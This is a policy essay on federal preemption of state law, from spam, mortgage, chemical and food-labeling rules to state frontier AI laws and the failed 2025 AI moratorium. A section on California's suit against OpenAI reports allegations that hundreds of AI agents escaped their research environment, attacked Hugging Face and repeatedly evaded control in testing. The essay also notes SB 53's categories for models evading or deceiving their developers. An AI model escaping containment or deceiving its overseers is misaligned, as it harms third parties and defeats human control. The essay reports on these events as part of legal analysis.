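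They first compared national banks' loans in states with strong lending laws against the same kind of lender's loans elsewhere, adjusting for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other factors. Before the 2004 rules, a fixed-rate refinancing loan from a national bank had 35% lower odds of serious delinquency in a state with a strong law. Afterwards the gap was only 14%. Some of this change could have come from the housing boom rather than from preemption, so the researchers then divided out the change among independent mortgage companies in the same states:

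Preemption effect = (banks' odds ratio after ÷ before) ÷ (independents' odds ratio after ÷ before)

A result above 1 means the banks' loans deteriorated more. For fixed-rate refinance loans, the result was about 1.20, a 20% increase in the odds of serious delinquency, both for loans made later in 2004 and for those made in 2005 and 2006.

There was practically no effect for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the result was 1.012 for 2004 loans and 0.998 for later ones. For home purchases, the banks did about as well as the independents or slightly better. The researchers suggest that this is because most state laws were stricter about refinancing, so the banks gained less freedom in the purchase market. That is plausible for purchases, but it does not explain why the two kinds of refinancing loan differed.

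The same team's journal article, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), also found a relatively larger increase in default risk among loans exempt from strong state laws. Its results were most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report had found almost nothing. In both versions the effect runs in the same direction and matters mainly for refinancing, but the results differ enough by loan type that the 20% figure should be given little weight.

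The comparison has problems in both versions. The 2010 sample included only higher-risk mortgages that lenders had sold to investors and that were still active in December 2006, so it missed any that had failed earlier. Almost a quarter of the mortgages came from California. The calculation also assumes that the gap in risk between banks and independent companies would have stayed the same without the new rules, while lending standards were falling across the industry.

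The loan terms that lenders offered are consistent with the default results. Before 2004, national banks in states with strong laws had 67% lower odds of making a loan with risky features in fixed-rate refinancing than national banks elsewhere. In 2005 and 2006, their odds were only 50% lower. Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, found that national banks made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties or with balances that could grow over time. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors also began offering riskier terms, as far as state law let them. If preemption led competitors to do this, the comparison with independent companies understates the harm, because those companies' loans got worse too.

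Preemption also spread as lenders changed charters or owners. Some banks, including JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, switched to national charters after the ruling, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. In states with lending laws, federally exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. The OCC still oversaw its banks' lending, but largely through examinations and non-binding guidelines, which Ding and colleagues describe as less strict and more opaque than the state laws they displaced.

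The lending research suggests that some state laws had been restraining risky refinancing and that national banks took more risks once those laws no longer bound them. It does not show that preemption was a main cause of the financial crisis. Independent mortgage companies, which stayed under state law throughout, had higher default risk than national banks for every product studied. Bailey, in *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption*, disputes that preemption contributed to the crisis at all. Borrowers may also have gained something from easier credit. In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, Di Maggio and Kermani (2015) treat the 2004 rules as an expansion in the supply of credit and study how that expansion affected house prices and the wider economy.

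Congress partly reversed the OCC's preemption of state law in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Under the U.S. Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*, a state consumer finance law is now generally preempted only if it discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. The OCC must make preemption decisions case by case, support them with substantial evidence on the record, and review each one at least every five years. State law again applies in full to national banks' subsidiaries, unless they are national banks themselves.

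Since the reversal, the OCC has reaffirmed its broad view of preemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*. In 2024, the Supreme Court was still explaining to lower courts how to apply the narrower test.

### Chemicals and the preemption pause

The federal Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 was so hard to use that a court overturned most of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s asbestos ban in 1991 for lack of evidence. States began to regulate chemicals themselves. Their laws raised fears of a fragmented system and gave momentum to federal reform, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. Congress amended TSCA on June 22, 2016, requiring the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals and giving it more workable powers to restrict them.

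The amended section 18 preempts state restrictions at two points in this process. The first comes once the EPA has designated a chemical as high-priority and defined the scope of its risk evaluation, when states may not adopt new restrictions on the risks and uses within that scope. Lawyers call this the preemption pause, and it is unusual because it applies even if the EPA has not restricted the chemical and never does.

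The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its legal deadline, which is three years from the start of the evaluation, with a possible six-month extension. States may then act until the EPA reaches a final decision. If the agency issues a rule restricting the chemical, state restrictions on the same risks and uses generally end when the rule takes effect, although a state may keep a requirement identical to the federal one.

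If the EPA instead finds no unreasonable risk, that finding also bars existing and new state restrictions within the scope of its evaluation (Bloomberg Law, *TSCA Preemption*).

Congress gave the states a good deal in return:

- States may go on enforcing restrictions on specific chemicals that they adopted before April 22, 2016, and may keep acting under state laws that were in force on August 31, 2003. The second exemption protects California's Proposition 65, the 1986 law behind the state's warnings about cancer-causing chemicals.
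- They may require companies to report information that no federal law already requires.
- Injured people may still sue under state law.
- A state may apply for a waiver from the pause. The EPA must grant one if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor cause a violation of federal law. It must also grant one if the state enacted or proposed its restriction early enough in the federal process.

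The EPA has 110 days to decide on a waiver from the pause. If it misses the deadline, the state's application is approved automatically. Waivers from permanent preemption are harder to get because the EPA may refuse them and the state has to show compelling conditions.

The Washington State Department of Health concluded in *Pre-emption question* that the pause on state action would not cover four flame retardants that the EPA had begun reviewing under an older program, or the first ten chemicals evaluated under the new law. The EPA named its first 20 high-priority chemicals in December 2019, and the pause began when it defined the scope of their evaluations in 2020. The agency had not finished any of those evaluations when the last possible deadline passed in mid-2023. Without an expiry date on the pause, the EPA's delays would have kept states from acting for longer.

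A testing law designed this way would stop a state from restricting a frontier model while federal testers were evaluating it, but the state would regain that power on day 31 even if the testers had not finished. This would limit states much less than a permanent ban on state licensing. The statute would have to set the expiry date, because if the pause lasted until testing was complete, the federal government would control how long states had to wait.

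### Vermont's food labels

Vermont's Act 120, which took effect on July 1, 2016, was the first state law in force to require labels on food produced with genetic engineering. *Public Law 114–216* (2016), which President Obama signed on July 29, ended Vermont's requirement at once. The Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2016) announced that the state would stop enforcing Act 120 as of August 2. Greenberg Traurig's *President Obama Signs GMO Labeling Bill into Law* (2016) noted that laws in Alaska, Connecticut and Maine that had not yet taken effect also became moot.

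The federal law gave the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) two years to write a national disclosure standard. The *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018) appeared about five months late, on December 21, 2018. It took effect the following February, but companies did not have to comply until January 1, 2022. For nearly five and a half years, states could not require these labels and no company had a binding federal duty to provide them. The FRONTIER Act, one of the 2026 House bills on AI, would also leave a delay between preemption and working audits.

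The gap arose because Congress wrote two preemption clauses into the law. One allows only state requirements identical to the federal disclosure duty, for foods that are "the subject of" the national standard. Under that clause alone, Vermont could have argued that its law survived until a standard existed. The other clause, section 295, forbids any state requirement about labeling whether food is genetically engineered, and does not mention the standard. Two lawyers, Harrison and Jackson (2017), noted that section 295 is in a different subtitle from USDA's timetable and concluded that it applied immediately. USDA had taken the same position three days after the signing.

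The federal law also required less than a plain statement on the package. Manufacturers could choose among text, a symbol and a digital link, so a shopper might have to scan a code to see the disclosure. Congress exempted restaurants and very small manufacturers and gave USDA no power to recall food over a missing disclosure.

USDA's bioengineered food disclosure standard is still in dispute. On October 31, 2025, a federal appeals court rejected USDA's rules on digital links and its exclusion of many highly refined foods, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA’s Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). The existing rule stayed in effect while the case went back to the lower court, which set April and May 2026 deadlines for the parties to submit their views on the digital-link rules, according to the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *9th Circuit Court tells USDA’s Agricultural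 Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*.

Vermont's brief success still changed what companies did. Attorney General William Sorrell, quoted in Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law* (2016), said many companies had begun disclosing genetically engineered ingredients and that the state had spurred Congress to act. IDFA's *Vermont Will Not Enforce Food Labeling Law*, a statement from the dairy industry's trade association, described the same month as a burden, with some companies changing their labels and others pausing shipments to the state. People outside Vermont eventually gained, because the federal standard has required at least some disclosure in every state since 2022.

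The timing of each change helps to show what states gave up:

| Subject | When state rules gave way | When federal duties began |
|---|---|---|
| Junk email | January 1, 2004 | January 1, 2004 |
| National bank mortgages | February 12, 2004 (August 2003 for one bank in Georgia) | February 12, 2004 |
| High-priority chemicals | New restrictions: when the EPA defines the scope of its evaluation | When a final rule takes effect, if there is one |
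| Genetically engineered food | July 29, 2016 | January 1, 2022 |

A federal duty that starts on time can still be weak, as the email and mortgage rules show. But for food labels and chemicals, Congress could have narrowed the gap by preempting state rules only once the federal rules applied.

### California's car emissions waiver

California's waiver under the Clean Air Act shows that Congress can set a national standard and still allow a stricter state standard. Congress created the waiver in 1967 only for California, which had begun regulating exhaust before the federal government did. The EPA must waive preemption for California's standards unless it finds one of a few specific faults, for example that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions." Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt standards identical to California's.

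This arrangement addresses much of the industry's fear of 50 different rules, because carmakers face at most two sets of standards. The EPA has granted California dozens of waivers over more than half a century, and national rules have sometimes followed the state's. For example, California adopted greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2004, and the federal government adopted comparable ones in 2010. A similar arrangement for AI might let one or two states with the necessary expertise license frontier models and allow other states to copy their rules.

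The Clean Air Act's exception for California's vehicle emission standards is weak because the state needs federal permission to use it. The EPA refused a waiver for the state's greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. In 2019 the agency withdrew a later waiver covering greenhouse gases and electric cars, then restored it in 2022.

In 2025 Congress passed three resolutions canceling waivers that the EPA had granted for California's rules on cars and trucks, including a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in 2035. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent agency rules by a simple majority in the Senate, although both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the act did not cover the waivers. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states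 sued the same day.

The resolutions left the waiver provision in the Clean Air Act, but they bar the EPA from granting substantially the same waivers again unless Congress authorizes it. They also did not replace the blocked state rules with a new federal standard. A waiver system gives states more room than a flat ceiling, and this one lasted for decades, but it protects states only as long as Congress and the EPA tolerate the results.

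### Why companies ask for federal rules

Companies that oppose regulation often come to favor a federal law once states begin passing their own. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this "defensive preemption." A manufacturer that sells nationally may face several strict and inconsistent state rules, so it would rather have a single federal rule, especially if that rule is weaker and stops the states from going further. DeShazo and Freeman saw state climate laws pushing industry toward federal regulation in this way.

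All four fields show signs of this. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributes the CAN-SPAM Act's strong industry support to its preemption of state spam laws. The Senate passed its version 97–0 in October 2003, a month after California's governor signed the opt-in law. But Congress had been considering spam bills for years, so California's law probably sped up the federal one rather than causing it.

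States and cities passed their own laws against mortgage lending abuses that Congress had failed to curb, and lenders responded with an organized attack on those laws (Engel and McCoy, 2012, *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection*). Members of the Grocery Manufacturers Association spent millions of dollars to defeat state food-labeling laws and get the federal one passed, according to MediaPost. The 2016 chemical reform amendments fit the pattern more loosely because they also gave the EPA real power over companies.

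These four fields are a biased sample, since each is known for a federal law or rule that displaced state ones. State action does not always lead to preemption, and companies that want a federal ceiling may not get one. California began requiring companies to notify people of data breaches in 2003, and every other state had followed by 2018, but Congress did not pass a general law to replace the state ones.

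Defensive preemption can also leave many people better protected. Americans in states without a spam law, for example, gained the right to opt out.

Roderick Hills, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Against Preemption* (2007) that courts should generally leave state law in force unless Congress has clearly displaced it. He reasons mainly from how Congress behaves. Its members often prefer to avoid divisive questions because any vote will anger somebody. Consumer groups usually lack the influence to force a vote, but national businesses have lobbyists and money. If state laws remain in force, businesses that dislike them have a reason to take the question to Congress, which must then debate it openly and write down what it wants to preempt. If courts or agencies remove the state laws first, those businesses no longer have a reason to seek federal legislation, and Congress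 can keep avoiding the question.

Hills's argument helps explain why it matters how a federal ceiling on state rules is created. Vermont's law led food companies to go to Congress, which had to pass a disclosure requirement, though a slow and weak one, to displace the state law. National banks did not need such a bargain because the OCC gave them the preemption they wanted by regulation. Congress did not rewrite the preemption standard for those banks until 2010, after the foreclosure crisis.

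Hills's critics can fairly point to problems with this argument. Congress may take years to respond, and in the meantime companies face conflicting or badly drafted state laws, as mortgage lenders did in Georgia. Open debate also doesn't guarantee a strong federal law. Congress debated spam in public and still voted for an opt-out rule by huge margins.

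## The state frontier AI laws that preemption would reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier models. These are mainly transparency, reporting and audit laws, and none requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. An access-only testing law with a ceiling would therefore displace less existing state law than the license in the 30-day example suggests, but it would stop states from adopting such a license later.

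### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international rules through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarizes the bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, along with some fine-tuned models. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, which became known as the kill switch. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

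Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later has the same limitation. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on companies with large revenues.

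After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a different approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In its June 2025 report, the group emphasized transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety law.

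The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers," meaning frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

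A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments for a new model, but it can wait until the day of release. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Employees who work on serious safety risks are protected if they report a danger or a violation.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A model must pose a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

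- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The model in the 30-day example, which gives usable help with attacks on power grids, might fall outside this definition. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself, but it doesn't list helping human hackers. Even if it did cover this danger, the developer could publish its assessment and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed that.

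Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for violations of these duties, for up to $1 million each. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to count as a large developer.

Few companies have these duties. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, all made by xAI or OpenAI. The number has probably grown since then because developers have released newer models.

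### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Early versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act were stricter than SB 53. They would have required outside audits and prohibited developers from deploying high-risk models, according to CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she made her signature conditional on amendments. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity."

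Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law but adds a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules as well as enforce the act, so New York could add detail to its requirements without passing another law.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, and the first to require outside audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

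The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

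| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audits: January 1, 2028) |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
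| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Published summaries differ on New York's penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

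Of these laws, Illinois's comes closest to requiring a license. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the law gives officials no authority to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York also requires large developers to file information about their ownership and business. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing private auditors rather than AI models.

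How much of these state laws survived would therefore depend on the wording of the federal preemption clause. A clause that barred only state approval requirements, like the one for new cars in the Clean Air Act, would leave all three laws in force. A clause that barred any state safety duty specific to frontier models would void nearly everything in the table. An access-only testing law would not replace the public frameworks, the incident reports or the Illinois audits, though federal testers might learn more about a model's abilities than a state does from a company's published summary.

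Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws burden companies. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois has added to a patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The second view seems closer to the truth for frontier developers, because a company that reports incidents within 72 hours and commissions the Illinois audit would meet most of the requirements in the other two states, though it would still have to deal with three sets of officials. The patchwork complaint is stronger for other AI laws, such as those on chatbots and hiring, which vary more.

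Two of the states have chosen uniform rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Why the demanding bills failed

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones, which mostly required what leading companies already did, became law. Legislators also weakened the bills that passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not include that requirement. A later California Legislature analysis lists other concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million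 and the removal of whistleblower protection for contractors.

CSIS attributes much of this to industry opposition and to concern that the requirements were too prescriptive. It also suggests a "lock-in effect," in which the final version of SB 53 became a benchmark that other states copied.

The comparison covers only six state bills. Two of them, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending, so the pattern rests on one veto and three enactments. Illinois is also a partial exception because it passed the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

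CSIS expects pressure for stronger laws to grow, though a supporter of preemption could take this history as evidence that a ceiling would make little difference, since states seem unlikely to adopt licensing anyway. CSIS cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, and notes that no authority could have compelled the company to withhold it. Another developer might have released a similar model.

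### When federal compliance counts

SB 53 allows developers to follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses this option complies with the state's reporting rules by meeting the federal ones, and violates California law if it breaks them.

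Under SB 53, a developer that follows the federal rule satisfies only "this section," which deals with incidents. It would still have to publish its safety framework and its reports on new models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the provision as a safe harbor for federal standards similar to SB 53's, which could suggest that it covers the whole law.

Illinois has a broader exemption with a stricter condition. A designated federal rule can satisfy the entire act, but only if it requires equivalent independent audits as well as equivalent incident reporting.

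An access-only federal testing law would not qualify in either state because it would not require incident reports or audits. If Congress imposed duties as strict as the states', the federal law could qualify in both, and Congress could remove much of the duplication that companies complain about without preempting either state law.

### Can a bare framework comply?

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force. The first official figures on how it is working are due by January 1, 2027, in an anonymized report from the Office of Emergency Services on the incidents it has reviewed and another from the attorney general on whistleblower reports.

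A developer could probably comply with a framework that commits it to very little, because the law requires companies to describe their approach and then follow it. Detailed commitments are riskier because a developer can be fined for breaking them. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Outside reviewers have rated companies' safety practices poorly. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI that found "weak to very weak" risk management at every company with a published framework. The best scored 34%. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberterrorism. Requiring companies to follow frameworks like these does not by itself improve the frameworks. The Illinois audits have a similar limit, since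 an auditor could find that a company had complied fully with a weak framework.

SB 53 still improves on voluntary commitments by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers were already doing so, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The state can now penalize a large developer that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about following them. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and criticize the worst.

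### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also act against AI developers under laws not written for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and later subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

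The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI allegedly learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that the company admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

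The complaint's caption cites two California laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's unfair competition law, covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the opening paragraphs, but it could still play a part in the case because an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another law.

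Some of the alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 prohibits. The state says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalizes large developers that violate their published frameworks or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To bring a claim under SB 53, the state would have to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, or that its statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

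SB 53's reporting rules might not have covered the attack. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack met that test.

General law may also give California a stronger remedy than SB 53, which lets the attorney general seek only fines for violations of its safety and reporting duties. In its suit, the state seeks an injunction and abatement, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Such an order is the closest California now comes to having power over AI development. But the state must first prove its case, and it is acting months after the attack, whereas a licensing authority could refuse permission before any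 harm occurred.

The wording of a federal ceiling would determine whether suits like this one could continue. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would preserve generally applicable laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A broader clause that barred any state "requirement" for frontier models might block these suits, since similar wording blocked ordinary injury claims in *Riegel*. Even a savings clause for general law might not protect them, since Honda won in *Geier* despite a savings clause.

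## The 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws

Before any state had a frontier AI law, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators rewrote the ban several times in June and then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If the House version had become law with the rest of the bill on July 4, California could not have enforced SB 53, signed that September, until July 2035.

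### The ban in the House budget bill

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. It would also have barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time.

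The definitions covered much more than chatbots. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. Many credit and insurance formulas would qualify.

The bill exempted several kinds of state law:

- laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits and similar procedures so that people could adopt it more easily
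- requirements under federal law, and generally applicable laws that treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions
- reasonable fees that reflected costs and treated AI like comparable systems
- any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

The House added the criminal exemption and the limit to interstate commerce shortly before the vote, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-113* recommended a closed rule, under which members could not offer amendments on the floor, so they could not vote on the ban separately from the bill's tax and spending provisions. The bill passed on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

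The ban would have all but eliminated targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing," according to *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. General federal law, such as the prohibition on deceptive business practices, would still have applied to AI companies. But no federal statute required developers of frontier models to test them, report accidents or admit government testers, and the bill created no such duty.

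Even the 30-day testing law would give the public more than the House bill, since federal officials would at least learn that a model was dangerous. The House bill also set no deadline for a national AI standard, although Congress had set one for food labels when it ended Vermont's requirement.

### The Senate's broadband condition

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation bills must comply with the Byrd rule, which, according to the Center for American Progress, bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose budget effects are incidental to their policy purpose. Any senator can object to such a provision, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year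 moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal funding. On June 5 the committee released a version that added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet. Roll Call (2025) reported that a state would have to pause its AI rules to be eligible. The Center for American Progress argued that the text omitted this condition and would have banned state AI rules whether or not a state took the money.

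Later in June the committee tied the ban more closely to broadband funds and renamed it a "temporary pause." The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the new text. Cruz said the procedural issue was settled.

Senators still disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz described an optional $500 million program. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the condition applied to all $42.45 billion in BEAD. The Commerce Department had committed that money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that a state would have had to certify that it had paused its AI laws before it could do so. Utah, for example, had $317 million waiting and already required some businesses to tell customers when they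 were dealing with AI. Axios (2025) reported that an advocate at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed the ban, read the text in much the same way as Cantwell.

The last version of the text, printed in the Congressional Record, gives some support to both senators. It would have let the Commerce Department take back grants from a state that broke the pause, but only if the state had received some of the new $500 million. A state that accepted even a small share might have risked its entire grant, because the clause applied to "grant funds awarded" to the state and did not single out the new funds. The two senators were still arguing about this on the day of the final debate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

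### The five-year deal and the vote

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the main Republican obstacles to the ban. She did not want to lose her state's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* lists new exemptions for state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness.

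The new exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded within hours that the deal probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is arguably disproportionate by design. Arnold and Bullock also expected companies to be able to sue under the provision, so a state might have to defend each law in court before enforcing it.

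A supporter of the deal at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected this reading in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that the deal simply named some of the general laws that the pause had never covered. Cruz may well have intended this. But the earlier text had exempted general laws without this burden test, and a court would have had to give the added words some meaning.

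The deal lasted about a day. More than 130 organizations objected to it, and Axios reported particular criticism of the burden test. Blackburn then withdrew her support. She was willing to let federal laws displace state ones, but Alvarez quotes her explanation that Congress could not block state protections until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy.

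The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) for June 30 lists the five-year amendment as withdrawn, then records a 99–1 vote for Blackburn's new amendment, which struck the whole AI section. Senators cast that vote early on July 1, during an all-night session. They passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed on July 3, and Trump signed the bill the next day, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

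Fewer senators opposed preemption than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed. Alvarez, an opponent of the ban, also attributes its defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of the budget process rather than to near-unanimous support for state AI laws.

Opposition outside the Senate was unusually broad. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Senator Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

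### How three state rules would have fared

The House text would have barred states from enforcing a duty to report AI incidents, like the one in SB 53. Such a duty explicitly regulates AI models and imposes a "documentation" or "other" requirement that makers of ordinary software do not face. Because SB 53 punishes violations with civil fines, the exemption for laws with criminal penalties would not have applied.

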